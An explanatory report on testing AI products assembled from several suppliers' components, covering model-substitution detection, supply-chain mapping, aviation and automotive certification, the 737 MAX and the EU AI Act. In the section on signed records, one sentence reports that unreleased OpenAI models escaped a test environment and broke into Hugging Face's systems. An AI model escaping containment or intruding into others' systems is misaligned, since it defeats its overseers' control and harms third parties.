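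A developer with access to the whole chain can estimate the slopes by varying the application and recording the final score. Without that access, the developer has to multiply the slopes that the suppliers report, using the chain rule from calculus. Suppose an extra year of experience raises the first service's output by 2 points, each of those points raises the second's by 3, and each of those raises the final score by 0.5. The slope for the whole chain is

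2 × 3 × 0.5 = 3

If every firm overestimates its slope by 10%, the combined estimate is 3 × 1.1³, or about 4, which is 33% too high. With ten firms, it would be 159% too high.

In practice, some errors are too high and others too low. Hopkins and colleagues allowed for this by treating them as random, with an average of zero. For a straight chain of d models, they proved that

expected squared error ≤ C^(d−1) × e + K × (1 + C + … + C^(d−2))

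Here e is the error in the explanation of the model furthest upstream. C depends on how strongly the models respond to their inputs and how noisy the firms' estimates are, and K is another constant. With C = 2, K = 1 and e = 1, the limit is 1 for a single model and 15 for a chain of four. This growth is exponential only if C is above 1, although the paper describes it as exponential. With C = 0.5 and the other values unchanged, the limit never exceeds 2, however long the chain.

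The researchers also simulated chains that branch, with several parents for each model. They trained small neural networks on artificial data, explained 100 decisions in each of 50 trials, and compared the multiplied slopes with those from the whole chain. The directions of the two explanations differed more as the chain grew longer and as each model had more parents. An applicant who used the multiplied slopes to decide what to improve would also have had to change more about herself to reverse the decision than one who used the whole chain's slopes.

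The hiring company could avoid the problem by querying the suppliers' services itself, but one explanation typically takes hundreds or thousands of queries, and the suppliers charge for each. The theorem is about slopes, so it doesn't apply directly to test scores. But test reports carry a similar practical risk, because a firm that combines its suppliers' reports also combines their errors.

### Fairness choices made upstream

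The second case study in the same paper asks what a downstream developer inherits. The researchers trained more than 10,000 image classifiers to tell land birds from water birds. The background of the photo, land or water, stood in for a sensitive attribute such as sex, since it correlates with the type of bird but shouldn't affect the answer. The upstream developer's model was trained to minimise

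loss = classification error + α × unfairness

A higher α puts more weight on fairness. The downstream developer then retrained only the last layer of that model, using its own α and definition of fairness. Both values of α ranged from 0 to 25.6.

The stronger the upstream fairness constraint, the more accuracy the downstream developer had to give up for a given level of fairness. The upstream developer's definition of fairness also affected this trade-off more than the downstream developer's did. Hopkins and colleagues stress that this is not a reason to avoid fairness constraints upstream, because any design choice, including ignoring fairness, can limit what later developers do.

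Their theory helps explain the result. Suppose the upstream model's output barely depends on an applicant's sex, and the downstream developer wants its own output to depend barely on age. Then

(εᵥ / εₚ) × C₅ ≤ ‖r‖ ≤ ηᵥ × C₆

where εₚ and εᵥ measure how much the upstream and downstream outputs depend on sex, ηᵥ measures how much the downstream output depends on age, and ‖r‖ is the size of the weights in the retrained layer. C₅ and C₆ vary with the models. Take C₅ = 1 and C₆ = 100. If retraining makes the output five times as dependent on sex as it was upstream, ‖r‖ must be at least 5, so ηᵥ must be at least 0.05. If retraining makes it 20 times as dependent, ηᵥ must be at least 0.2.

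So fine-tuning can undo the upstream developer's work, and a buyer can't assume that a model is fair because the upstream model passed a fairness test. The constraint may still affect some other property that nobody compared. Both the theory and the experiment cover only retraining of the last layer. A developer who retrains the whole model has more freedom, so the effect might be weaker.

### Cascades that cross company boundaries

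Neumann and Singh call it a "cascade" when one component's effects flow into the next and build up. In their example, an employee tells a company's mental health chatbot, "I'm feeling overwhelmed." A database adds her recent messages about deadlines and working late. An outside service classifies the combined text as a mental health crisis, which brings in a crisis plan, and a language model writes a therapeutic reply based on that plan. As a result, her passing complaint becomes a high-priority case with a formal report.

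A test of the language model would find nothing wrong, because a therapeutic reply is appropriate when the input describes a crisis. A test of the whole application might reveal the unnecessary report, but only if the tester thought to combine a mild complaint with a history of late nights. Even then, it would not show whether the database supplied too much information, the classifier was too sensitive or the rule for filing reports was too strict.

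Neumann and Singh point out that publishing the model's weights wouldn't solve this, because the services around the model can remain closed. Their paper proposes a way of thinking about audits and a research agenda, but it doesn't measure how often cascades cause harm. A company that ran every part of the chatbot could often find the cause by changing one part and repeating the conversation. Finding the cause is hardest when the database, the classifier and the model belong to different firms, each with its own logs.

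### How large is the supply chain?

Cen, Gailmard and colleagues (2026) present the most detailed public map of the industry in *Mapping the AI Supply Chain*. They started with 36 developers of large models and searched for news articles, press releases and company blogs about their deals from November 2022 to October 2026. A language model then extracted relationships from more than 13,000 documents. After filtering, the map had 4,520 organisations and 37,472 links. It shows organisations rather than components, and its links include investments and partnerships as well as supplies.

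| Company | Links | Organisations within two steps downstream |
|---|---|---|
| Google | 1,345 | 1,773 |
| NVIDIA | 1,163 | 1,817 |
| Microsoft | 1,031 | 1,737 |
| OpenAI | 981 | 1,569 |
| Anthropic | 771 | 1,598 |

Some customers reach a model through another firm. One entry describes ByteDance as using OpenAI's models through a licence from Microsoft. A change by either supplier could then affect what ByteDance receives.

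The best-connected 10% of companies had about 80% of all the relationships between companies. To express this concentration as one number, Cen and colleagues added up the squares of the companies' shares and took the inverse:

1 / (s₁² + s₂² + …)

Shares among the 3,677 companies in this part of the map were as concentrated as if 51 companies had held equal shares. The equivalent number was 27.6 for the 1,204 companies with links involving models, and 18.4 for the 740 involved in chips and computing. A fault at one of the most connected firms could therefore reach a large part of the industry.

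Cen and colleagues conclude that concentration is rising, but their measures conflict. The share held by the best-connected 10% has risen, but so has the inverse figure, and a rise in that figure indicates less concentration. The map leaves out private contracts and covers the large model developers best, since the search began with them. When the researchers checked 50 entries by hand, 45 were fully correct, one had an error, and the sources for the other four were no longer available.

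Even a complete map of companies would give little idea of how many models exist. Cen and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Laufer and others that covered two million models on the sharing platform Hugging Face alone. Many models also have several hosts. According to *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025), the gateway OpenRouter, which passes requests on to other firms, offers more than 500 models from over 60 providers. If a shop rents its model this way, a test result applies only to the version and host tested.

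### The same name, a different model

Providers usually let customers request a fixed version of a model, but they may still change the software and hardware that run it, or adjust the model itself to block a new attack. *Log Probability Tracking* also notes that outsiders do not monitor most of these services.

A small change is hard to detect from text alone. Suppose an update lowers the probability that the model's next word is "refund" from 62% to 58%. By the usual formula for comparing two proportions, a tester would need about 2,350 answers from each version for an 80% chance of detecting the change. Some services also return the logarithms of these probabilities. The logarithms vary slightly even when nothing has changed, but the paper's statistical test allows for this variation and can detect a single step of further training. However, only 23% of the OpenRouter services that the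 researchers could reach returned probabilities on request.

Hosts can also change a model to save money. They commonly do this by quantization, which stores the model's parameters with less precision so that it needs less memory. A dishonest host can also serve a cheaper model under the original's name. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) identified the models behind unofficial resellers from the style of their answers. One reseller charged the official price for GPT-5, but the answers matched GLM-4-9B, a small open model. It also sold a "Gemini 2.0 Flash" whose answers matched the newer Gemini 2.5 Flash, at about seven times the price of 2.5 Flash. The newer model may well be better, but the customer's test results would still be for the wrong model.

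AI agents can bring in new suppliers even when no firm replaces a part. Neumann and Singh expect more agents to search for suitable tools while they work and assemble a supply chain for each task. If the shop's assistant could pick any three of 20 outside tools for jobs such as tracking parcels and translating messages, there would be 1,140 possible sets, not counting the order in which it uses them or any new tools that appear later. The shop could restrict the assistant to a short list of tools it has tested, but this would make the assistant somewhat less flexible.

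### Are two hosts serving the same model?

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, developed a test that needs only text. The tester sends the same prompts to a trusted copy of the model and to the host, several times each, with the randomness setting at its normal level. Two answers get one point for every position at which they have the same token. The tester then calculates

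D = average score within the trusted answers + average score within the host's answers − 2 × average score between the two groups

If both groups come from the same model, an answer resembles those in the other group as much as those in its own, and D is close to 0. If answers agree in 12 positions on average within each group but in only 9 across the groups, then D = 12 + 12 − (2 × 9) = 6.

That could still be luck. To check, the tester can pool all the answers, split them at random into two new groups, recalculate D, and repeat this many times. If fewer than 5% of the random splits give a D of 6 or more, the tester concludes that the models differ.

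With 25 prompts and ten answers to each, the test had a median power of 77.4%, so it caught a typical alteration about three times in four. The alterations were several levels of quantization and a watermark, which is a hidden statistical pattern in the text. The test was much weaker against the mildest quantization. It also detected fine-tuning more than half the time after one pass through a small dataset, even when the data was code and the test prompts came from Wikipedia. An update meant for programmers could therefore change how a model writes to the shop's customers.

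In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues tested 31 services from nine companies that offered Meta's Llama models, for less than $1 per test. Eleven services gave answers that differed from those of Meta's published weights. At the strict threshold they used, fewer than one would be expected to fail by chance. All of Perplexity's services failed the test, and one differed from the original about as much as a different model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, did. Liang, a co-author, had co-founded Together AI, whose services all passed. The paper discloses this interest and states that no provider received the results before publication.

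A failed test doesn't show that a host is dishonest or even that its service is worse. When the researchers compared hosts on programming problems, the distance between their answers explained only about 39% of the variation in how much their accuracy differed. Results also depend on the prompts. One of Fireworks AI's services passed with the Wikipedia prompts but failed with programming problems and general instructions, so the shop should test with questions like those its customers send.

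A host can avoid detection by substituting another model for only some of its answers. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) found that when a fifth of the answers came from a substitute, the test detected the substitution only about 5% of the time, no better than its false-alarm rate. The paper also found large differences between genuine copies of the same model running on different software.

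*API-TAIL* (2026), a newer test from the company TokenRhythm Technologies, tries to solve both problems. It uses the advertised model to calculate how surprising each answer is. Honest differences in settings tend to shift all the answers together, so the test adjusts for a shared shift and then counts the individual answers that are still very surprising. Across 26 apparently honest services, it raised a false alarm at most 6.9% of the time. The table shows how often it caught a host that replaced 10% of Qwen3.8-27B's answers, using 200 ordinary requests:

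| Substitute | Chance of detection |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 100% |
| Qwen3.8-Flash, a smaller relative | 99% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, the previous version, from an outside host | 69% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, from the developer's own platform | 0% |

The last figure stayed at 0% with 400 requests. The company tried 16 combinations of substitute and settings, and the three with the lowest detection rates all involved this previous version. The test is therefore good at detecting a different or smaller model but unreliable when a host quietly keeps serving the previous version.

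Both tests need a trusted copy of the model for comparison, which the shop lacks because the developer of a closed model doesn't publish one. The shop can instead save answers from the day it tested the assistant and use Gao and colleagues' method to compare later answers with them. That might reveal a change, but it can't show whether the host was serving the right model to begin with.

### When a model disappears overnight

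On 12 June 2026, Anthropic received a US government order to stop all foreign nationals, including its own employees, from using two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). Anthropic disagreed with the order but complied. It had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Its other models stayed available.

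ABC News' *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline* (2026) reports that Fable 5 had gone on general release only that week, so few products can have depended on it for long. But any product that did rely on it had to switch models at once, with no time for the request-by-request comparison that a planned upgrade calls for. The government's order also shows that a party outside the supply chain can control a component. The customers had no contract with the government, and the supplier couldn't keep the service running even if it wanted to.

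The models came back on 1 July, 19 days after the order. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* reports that they returned with additional restrictions. If the new safeguards block a request to Fable 5, the user is redirected to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, according to the Free Press Journal. A customer who had tested Fable 5 in early June therefore couldn't assume the results still held in July, even though the model's name hadn't changed. The safeguards concern hacking, so a kettle shop might rarely trigger them, but a company that uses the model to look for security flaws in its own software would have much more to retest.

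An integrator can prepare by choosing a replacement model in advance and running the same tests on it. The replacement may need a different prompt to work well, so the integrator should test the complete assistant with each model and store both versions. It should also repeat the tests on the replacement version whenever it changes its documents or tools, or that version will be out of date when needed.

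### What suppliers can offer

Version pinning, or requesting a specific version of a model by name, is the easiest protection. It stops a supplier's routine upgrade from reaching the shop before the shop has tested it. It doesn't protect against changes to the host's software, and it would not have kept Fable 5 online. A pinned version may also miss safety improvements, so the shop has to choose between a model it has tested and one with the latest fixes.

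Signed records can show that a file hasn't changed. The supplier uses a hash function to compute a short code from the file, which would almost certainly be different if even one parameter changed, and signs the code with a secret key. The buyer can then recalculate the code and check the signature. This matters most for models that customers download. In July 2026, according to news reports collected by Cen and colleagues, unreleased OpenAI models escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. An intruder with such access might try to replace a model file, but the buyer could detect the swap by checking the signature if the signing key was stored elsewhere.

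A valid signature shows that the file is the one the supplier signed, not that it is safe. The shop can't check a signature on a rented model, because it never receives the file. In principle, a host could attach to each answer a mathematical proof that the right model produced it. Gao and colleagues cite a 2022 system that took 41 minutes to prove a single prediction by a small image model, which is far too slow for a chatbot.

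A bill of materials lists a product's components with the supplier and version of each. If the shop's suppliers provided one that traced the components' origins back far enough, the shop would discover that its filter and language model both derive from the same public model, and could test whether they miss the same attacks. When someone finds a fault in that public model, the shop could also check within minutes whether its own system is affected. But suppliers may refuse to name their own sources, and an agent that chooses its tools as it works would need a new list for every conversation.

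Even a complete list of components doesn't show how they behave together. The shop's bill of materials would be the same whether the input filter ran before or after the document search. It would also list the agent that changes bank details and the agent that pays refunds as separate entries, each of which looks harmless.

Suppliers' test reports can fill in some of what a list leaves out. A useful report includes the version tested, the host, the settings and the kind of input, so that the shop can judge how closely the test resembles its own use. The supplier should also send a new report when any of these change. The shop would want the moderation company to provide the messages its filter missed, not just the miss rate, because the shop could run those messages through its language model to find out which ones get past both.

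Some questions require access to the suppliers' systems. An auditor could trace a bad reply through several firms if each one recorded what it received and sent under a shared request number. Neumann and Singh recommend research on this kind of tracing. They also warn that revealing a product's safety instructions could help attackers get around those instructions, and suggest limited disclosure as a compromise. For the shop, an independent auditor might read the moderation company's logs but share only the conclusions. The auditor would still need permission from every firm that handled the request, and a small shop has little power to demand it.

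## Who has to test the assembled system?

Makers of aircraft, cars and medical devices also use other firms' parts, and in these industries the firm that puts the finished product on the market has long been responsible for testing it. A supplier's tests can save that firm some work, but it still has to test the parts together.

### Aircraft, cars and medical devices

Aircraft engineers commonly follow ARP4754B, a set of guidelines from the engineering society SAE International. According to Jama Software's *ARP4754B Explained*, they start with requirements for the whole aircraft and use them to derive requirements for each system, and then for each item (a piece of hardware or software). SAE International's *ARP4754B Guidelines for Development of Civil Aircraft and Systems* (2023) calls for both validation, which establishes that the requirements are the right ones, and verification, which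 establishes that the design meets them.

Suppose an aircraft has to stop within a certain distance on a wet runway. The braking system must therefore keep the wheels from locking, and its software must release a brake within 50 milliseconds when a wheel starts to slip. A bench test can show that the software reacts that quickly, but it takes a test of the whole aircraft, or a good simulation of it, to show that this is fast enough to stop the aircraft within the required distance.

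Information also has to go from component teams back to system engineers. The software team might decide to ignore wheel-speed readings for the first second after touchdown because they are noisy. Patmos Engineering's *ARP 4754A Introduction*, a guide to the previous edition, explains that the team must report such "derived requirements" to the engineers responsible for the system and its safety. Those engineers might point out that an airliner covers about 70 metres in that second.

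*A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (Davis, Martin and Moon, 2026) sums up aviation's approach to auditing in three conditions: the auditors are independent outsiders, the process is traceable and follows a standard, and the evidence comes from the same level as the requirement. A claim about the whole aircraft therefore needs a test of the whole aircraft. Under *AC 20-174* (2011), the US Federal Aviation Administration's guidance on the earlier edition, the manufacturer still proposes how rigorously to develop each function and item, and justifies its choice.

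Car suppliers are more like AI developers, because they often design a part before they know which car it will go into. ISO 26262, the safety standard for electrical and electronic systems in cars, calls such a part a "safety element out of context". The supplier writes down its assumptions about the car and develops the part to fit them. The assumptions might cover timing or the safety level of the function, according to Intertek's *Exploring Safety Elements out of Context* (2026). The buyer also gets a safety manual, which ZVEI's *Best Practice Guideline* describes as listing the constraints on using the part and the work needed to integrate it.

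These assumptions are one half of a contract, and the car maker has to check them. *Using Safety Contracts to Guide the Integration of Reusable Safety Elements*, by Šljivo, Gallina and colleagues, sets out the steps. The car maker establishes that the assumptions hold in its own car, tests the hardware and software together, combines them into a complete function with at least a sensor, a controller and an actuator, and tests that function in the vehicle. If the supplier assumed a speed reading every 10 milliseconds and the car delivers one every 20, the supplier's test results don't apply to this car.

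The standard has gaps that matter for AI. Šljivo and colleagues point out that it lists the information a buyer needs but gives no guidance on how to capture and check the assumptions systematically. According to BSI's *Road vehicles. Functional safety. Supporting processes*, it also doesn't cover nominal performance, meaning how well a system works when nothing has malfunctioned. A language model that invents a refund policy usually hasn't malfunctioned in this sense.

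Medical-device makers often have to use software whose history they don't know. IEC 62304, the standard for medical-device software, calls it SOUP, for "software of unknown provenance". The term covers general software not developed for medical devices and older software without adequate records. For all but the lowest-risk software, the manufacturer has to specify what the component must do and what it needs to run, and check the supplier's published list of bugs for any that could contribute to a hazard. The manufacturer also records the exact version and assesses updates before adopting them. A rented language model would fit this scheme badly, since its developer can't list its errors the way a software company lists bugs and may change the model on its own servers.

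Device makers also audit their suppliers, and Davis and colleagues cite an international audit programme that gives regulators full access to the audited systems. The kettle shop has no comparable access to its suppliers' systems.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

Aviation's rules did not prevent two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, which killed 189 people in Indonesia in October 2018 and 157 in Ethiopia in March 2019. The MAX's engines were larger than its predecessor's and tended to push the nose up in some conditions. To counter this, Boeing added software called MCAS. When the angle of attack (the angle at which the wing meets the oncoming air) was too high, MCAS moved the horizontal stabiliser on the tail to bring the nose down.

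The aircraft had two sensors for this angle, but a high reading from either one could activate MCAS. According to *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), by the NTSB, the US accident investigator, the left sensor on the Indonesian flight read about 20 degrees higher than the right, and the software commanded the nose down more than 20 times over one six-minute period. FAA (2021) put the reliance on a single sensor first in its list of safety issues. MCAS responded to the false reading as its designers intended, much as the tax program's deductions component correctly applied its rule to the wrong income.

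Boeing had tested how pilots would cope if MCAS activated by mistake. Engineers moved the stabiliser in a flight simulator as MCAS would and observed the pilots' response, but they did not simulate the false sensor reading that could cause the mistaken activation. In a real aircraft, the same reading also set off a stall warning that shakes the control column, and alerts that the speed and altitude readings on the two sides disagreed. The accident crews therefore faced several problems at once instead of the single one tested in the simulator. An integration test with a mock has the same weakness, because the mock reproduces one component's output without the other effects of the fault.

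Boeing assumed that pilots would quickly recognise the movement and correct it, and classified the hazard as "major", two levels below "catastrophic". Another crew had saved the same Indonesian aircraft on its previous flight by switching off the electric control of the stabiliser, but the safety case relied on pilots recovering every time.

JATR's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), a review by experts from the FAA, NASA and nine non-US aviation authorities, found that the certification documents never evaluated MCAS as a complete, integrated function. Descriptions and safety analyses were spread across several documents, some of them carried over from the older 737. Boeing's safety analysis covered revision C of the software requirements, under which MCAS operated only at high speeds. Revision D added low speeds, and the aircraft entered service with revision E. JATR found no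 documented safety analysis after revision C. According to NTSB, pilots did reassess the hazard in a simulator after the decision to extend MCAS to low speeds, and left its classification unchanged.

Another analysis had covered the case where one angle sensor fails completely and the other gives a false reading. Boeing already rated that outcome as catastrophic, so it didn't redo the analysis when it added MCAS. But MCAS made a single false reading far more dangerous, and Boeing missed this simpler, more likely failure because it had checked only the worst case.

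US rules for modified aircraft also contributed, because they let a manufacturer reassess only the parts it has changed and the areas those changes affect. JATR concluded that Boeing and the FAA had followed this process, and that it works for assessing separate changes but not their combined effects. Boeing had also chosen to follow ARP4754A, but applied it only to the changed areas. The shop would make the same mistake if it bought a new retriever and tested only that part.

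Independent oversight was also weak. The FAA had delegated much of the approval work to a unit of about 1,500 people inside Boeing, and an FAA office of 45 people oversaw that unit. JATR believed that more FAA involvement with MCAS would probably have led to a safer design, though it did not object to delegation itself.

A legal duty to test the whole product doesn't guarantee that the test includes the right faults, even for a company like Boeing, which was clearly responsible for the assembled aircraft and had far more access to its components than most AI integrators have to theirs. The overall record of aircraft certification is still excellent, with about one fatal airliner crash per 2.5 to 3 million flights in the five years before the review.

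### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act regulates models and systems separately. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows that the law's opening articles list providers of AI systems separately from providers of general-purpose models. A general-purpose model can do a wide range of tasks, and other firms can build it into their products. The definition of a provider, reproduced in Future of Life Institute's *Article 25*, covers a firm that develops a model or system, or has one developed, and brings it to market under its own name. It also covers a firm that puts such a system into service under its own name. The AI developer is therefore the provider of the shop's language model, and the shop is the provider of the assistant.

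Article 53 requires the provider of a general-purpose model to document how it trained and tested the model, and to give firms that build on the model enough information to understand what it can and can't do. Article 55 adds duties for providers of models that pose a "systemic risk", including evaluations in which testers try to make the model misbehave. Neither article requires the provider to test its customers' products.

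The duty to test an assembled system comes from the rules on high-risk uses, such as hiring and credit scoring, and on AI used as a safety component in certain products. Article 9 requires the provider to test a high-risk system before release, against measures and thresholds set in advance for its intended purpose. The provider's technical documentation must show that the system complies, and Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers* quotes the rule that authorities can ask for proof. A refund assistant is not normally high-risk, so these testing duties would not apply to the shop.

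That could change if the shop used AI for something else. Say it buys a ready-made chatbot for office work and instructs it to rank job applicants. European Commission's *Article 25* gives three ways in which a firm can become the provider of a high-risk system that someone else brought to market:

- It puts its own name on a system that is already high-risk, although a contract can divide the duties differently.
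- It substantially modifies a high-risk system, which remains high-risk.
- It changes the purpose of another system, which makes that system high-risk.

The shop has done the last of these, so it takes over the provider's duties, including the tests. Under a similar rule, a manufacturer that sells a medical device with a high-risk AI safety component under its own name counts as the provider of that component, even if another firm wrote the software.

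These rules don't apply yet. They were due to take effect in August 2026, but an amendment that entered into force on 27 July postponed them. Leaseurope's *New application dates high-risk AI system rules* (2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for those embedded in products. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) says compliance was harder than expected because technical standards and national arrangements for checking compliance were late. Systems already on the market when the rules start will mostly be exempt until their design changes significantly. Providers and users of high-risk systems meant for public authorities have until August 2030 to comply.

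No general US federal law sets separate testing duties for AI models and the systems built with them. Responsibility usually depends on the product. The FAA certifies aircraft and the Food and Drug Administration regulates medical devices, whether or not they contain AI. The government's main guide to AI risk, NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework*, covers third-party components but is voluntary. California's SB 53, enacted in 2025, puts duties on developers of the most powerful models, not on the firms that build products with them.

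### What an integrator can demand from its suppliers

An integrator's rights under the AI Act depend on what it is building and what it has bought:

| Situation | What the supplier has to provide |
|---|---|
| A firm builds any AI system on a general-purpose model | Information about the model's capabilities and limitations |
| A firm builds a high-risk system with another company's model, tool or service | A written agreement on the information, technical access and help the firm needs to comply |
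| A firm turns another company's AI system into a high-risk one | Technical documentation, known limitations and failure modes, and access for testing |
| A firm uses a free, open-source tool in a high-risk system | No written agreement, unless the tool is a general-purpose model |

The July 2026 amendment spelled out the list in the third row and added AI models to the rule in the second row. A supplier can avoid the duties in the third row by clearly stating that customers must not turn its system into a high-risk one. If the chatbot's vendor had put that in its terms, the shop would still have to test the hiring tool but could not use this rule to demand documents or access.

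Article 25 also doesn't mention a right to the model's weights or training data, and it protects trade secrets when the original provider hands over information. It doesn't require a supplier to keep an old version available or keep the service running. Davis and colleagues describe the case of Belo, an Argentine financial company that lost access to Anthropic's Claude without warning. The loss affected more than 60 accounts, and Belo could appeal only through an online form. Even a European firm in Belo's position would have to look to its contract for protection.

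The rule on written agreements leaves much to bargaining. A developer with thousands of customers can offer all of them the same terms, and a small integrator may have to accept them or go elsewhere. Breaches of these rules are punishable by fines, which gives suppliers a reason to cooperate. But both sides have to make the agreement, so an integrator that can't get one might also be in breach. The Act allows the EU's AI Office to publish model contract terms, and the Commission is to issue guidelines on Article 25. The guidelines could clarify how much a firm can modify a system before becoming its provider, a threshold that Davis and colleagues describe as ambiguous.

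### Few established ways to audit integration

A firm that has to test an assembled AI system will find little agreement on how to do it. Davis and colleagues screened 4,259 documents, mostly from academic databases, and found 58 on audits that cover more than the model. These audits examine how the parts of an AI system fit together, how the system fits into its surroundings, or how it works with other AI systems. Of the 58 documents, 65.5% proposed or conceptualised an approach instead of applying an existing one. The documents included more than 28 approaches and covered 33 qualities to assess.

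Only three of those qualities were specific to integration:

| Quality | What an auditor might check | Documents |
|---|---|---|
| Compatibility | Whether two components use matching software versions | 6 (10.3%) |
| Completeness | Whether a medical model's data covers every relevant country | 5 (8.6%) |
| Oversight | Whether social workers can overrule a program's risk score | 4 (6.9%) |

By contrast, 69.0% of the documents assessed technical performance, usually that of the model. Some presented the result as the system's performance. For example, one audit of skin cancer detection programs measured how many cancers the model caught. A clinic would also need to know whether its cameras produce suitable photos and what its doctors do when they disagree with the program.

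Two of aviation's three conditions were mostly unmet. Most of the audits had no independent outside auditor, and fewer than 5% of the documents referred to an established standard or certification. Davis and colleagues consider the third condition, evidence about the whole system, met because they selected only documents that cover more than the model. That seems too generous, since a document can discuss a whole system but report measurements of only its model, as the skin-cancer audit did.

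Suppliers and integrators rarely examined a product together. About a quarter of the documents involved outside vendors directly. At the drug company AstraZeneca, partners had supplied some of the data and models used in AI development, which limited what the company and its auditors could check.

The review probably understates how much integration testing companies do. Davis and colleagues ran their searches in November 2024, before many of today's agents existed, and would have missed most unpublished industry work. They also excluded technical standards and any benchmark that didn't mention auditing, which would have ruled out the experiments with different harnesses. The review is better evidence that the field lacks a shared method than that nobody tests assembled systems.

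### Should the duty fall on the developer or the integrator?

A duty to test works best when it falls on someone who can find the fault and fix it. For the shop's assistant, that depends on the fault:

| Fault | Who can find it | Who can fix it |
|---|---|---|
| The retriever returns an old refund policy | The shop | The shop |
| One agent can change a bank account and another can pay into it | The shop | The shop |
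| The model can help with a serious crime if someone removes its safeguards | The developer | The developer |
| An update makes the model ignore part of the shop's prompt | The shop, by repeating its tests | The developer, or the shop with a new prompt |
| The input filter and the model miss the same attacks | The shop, if its suppliers share the attacks they missed | Either supplier, or the shop with a different filter |

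The strongest argument for putting duties on the developer is that the developer can fix a fault once for everyone. Suppose a model gives dangerous advice in 0.01% of conversations, whatever product it is in. Finding a failure this rare takes about 30,000 trials. If 1,000 customers each tested for it, they would run 30 million trials to learn what the developer could have learned from 30,000. Many of those customers, including the shop, couldn't afford to run 30,000 trials.

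The developer's tests can't find the faults in the first two rows, though, because those faults don't exist until the shop assembles its assistant. Making the developer responsible for every product would also require it to foresee uses its customers haven't thought of yet. The developer might respond by refusing small customers or banning whole categories of use.

The integrator should therefore have to test the assembled system, and the developer should have to test the model and share what the integrator needs to know. The AI Act comes fairly close to requiring this for high-risk systems. Its main weakness is that it leaves much of the developer's help to negotiation, even though the integrator has a clear duty to test. For ordinary products like the shop's assistant, it guarantees information about the model but not access for testing or notice of each update.

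The car industry's rules suggest how to improve this. A car supplier that doesn't know how customers will use its part has to state its assumptions, and the car maker can then check them. The vendor of a general-purpose chatbot faces the same uncertainty, but under Article 25 it can prohibit high-risk uses in its terms and refuse to help with testing if a customer ignores those terms. A better rule would let the vendor restrict how customers use the chatbot but still require it to disclose the failures it knows about.

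## How can tests of the parts and of the whole be combined?

IMDA's Starter Kit suggests that an integrator test the whole system before its components. The shop first chooses the risks that matter and sets a pass mark for each, then runs end-to-end tests to find out whether the assistant reaches those marks. Component tests then help to explain failures and can reveal faults behind correct answers, as when the model gave the descaling advice from memory.

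This order applies to the final check before launch. IMDA also expects developers to run ordinary software tests on the parts, and running those first avoids wasting 300 test conversations on an assistant whose refund tool doesn't work.

### End-to-end tests first

IMDA recommends setting pass marks before testing, so that nobody moves them to suit the results. The shop could require the assistant to do at least as well as human staff, a competitor's product or the assistant's previous version. Litmus, a testing service for Singapore's government agencies, has a default pass mark of 95% safe responses. The mark allows some failures because most users are not attackers and no product can resist every attack. IMDA sets the mark at zero failures for illegal content, such as terrorist material.

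A test that requires zero failures can still pass an assistant that sometimes fails. IMDA suggests 100–200 prompts for a broad topic. If the assistant passes all 150 prompts in a test, the shop can conclude with 95% confidence only that the failure rate is below about 2%. Someone also has to read the failures, because an assistant that is right 99% of the time may do something dangerous in the other 1%.

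Resaro's *Testing the Performance of an LLM-based Search Assistant Application* explains how the testing firm followed this order with Singapore Airlines' search assistant, which answers travel questions from the airline's documents. Resaro used 2,800 questions. A language model generated about two-thirds of them, and the rest were altered versions of the airline's own test questions, with misspellings and synonyms like those of real customers. In the first stage, a judge model split each reply and each reference answer into separate claims and compared them:

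precision = claims in the reply that the reference answer supports / all claims in the reply

recall = claims in the reference answer that the reply contains / all claims in the reference answer

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose the shop's reference answer about cracked kettles makes four claims, and the assistant's reply makes five, of which three match. Precision is 60%, recall is 75% and F1 is 67%. The reply leaves out the 30-day limit, and the F1 score doesn't show why, so Resaro's second stage measured the retriever's precision and recall and the model's faithfulness on the same questions. If the retriever never returned the passage with the limit, the shop should work on the retriever. If the retriever did return the passage, the model left the limit out.

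The second stage takes little extra work once the first is in place, but the tester needs a log of the retrieved passages and a key that lists the right ones. Resaro explains the method but doesn't give the airline's scores, so the article doesn't show how many faults the second stage found.

The AI Verify Foundation's 2025 pilot, which paired 17 deployers with 16 testing firms, has the same limitation on a larger scale. The foundation chose not to collect the test results, so it can't say how often testing inside an application found something that output tests had missed. One of the pilot's four main recommendations was to "look under the hood", or test inside the application as well as its output. One reason was the added checks at Changi General Hospital. Another was the experience of CheckMate, a volunteer-run service that checks suspicious messages for scams, where testers designed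 better attacks once they knew what each step of the program passed to the next.

The pilot is more informative about the work and access that testing requires. Many of the pairs needed 50–100 hours of work over two to four weeks for all their tests together. In four of the 17 cases, the testers lacked detailed records of what happened inside the application, and in five, confidentiality, privacy or security rules hindered testing. The foundation considers tests inside the application necessary for agents. That is plausible, but only three of the applications used a language model to direct an agent's work, and the foundation's example of testing an agent step by step came from outside the pilot.

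### Measuring an interaction

Testing the parts after the whole can locate a faulty part. It is less helpful when two changes are harmless separately and harmful together. To measure that, the shop can run a factorial experiment, which tests every combination of the changes. Suppose it is considering a new retriever and a new system prompt, and it sends the same test messages to four versions of the assistant. The invented figures below are the rates of harmful answers:

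| | Old prompt | New prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Old retriever | 2% | 3% |
| New retriever | 3% | 9% |

Each change alone adds 1 point. If the effects simply added up, both changes together would give 4%. The actual rate is 9%, so the interaction is

9 − 3 − 3 + 2 = 5 points

The new retriever might return internal staff notes more often, while the new prompt tells the model to quote the retrieved passages in full. A shop that tested each change separately would approve both without testing the combined version, which could quote staff notes to customers.

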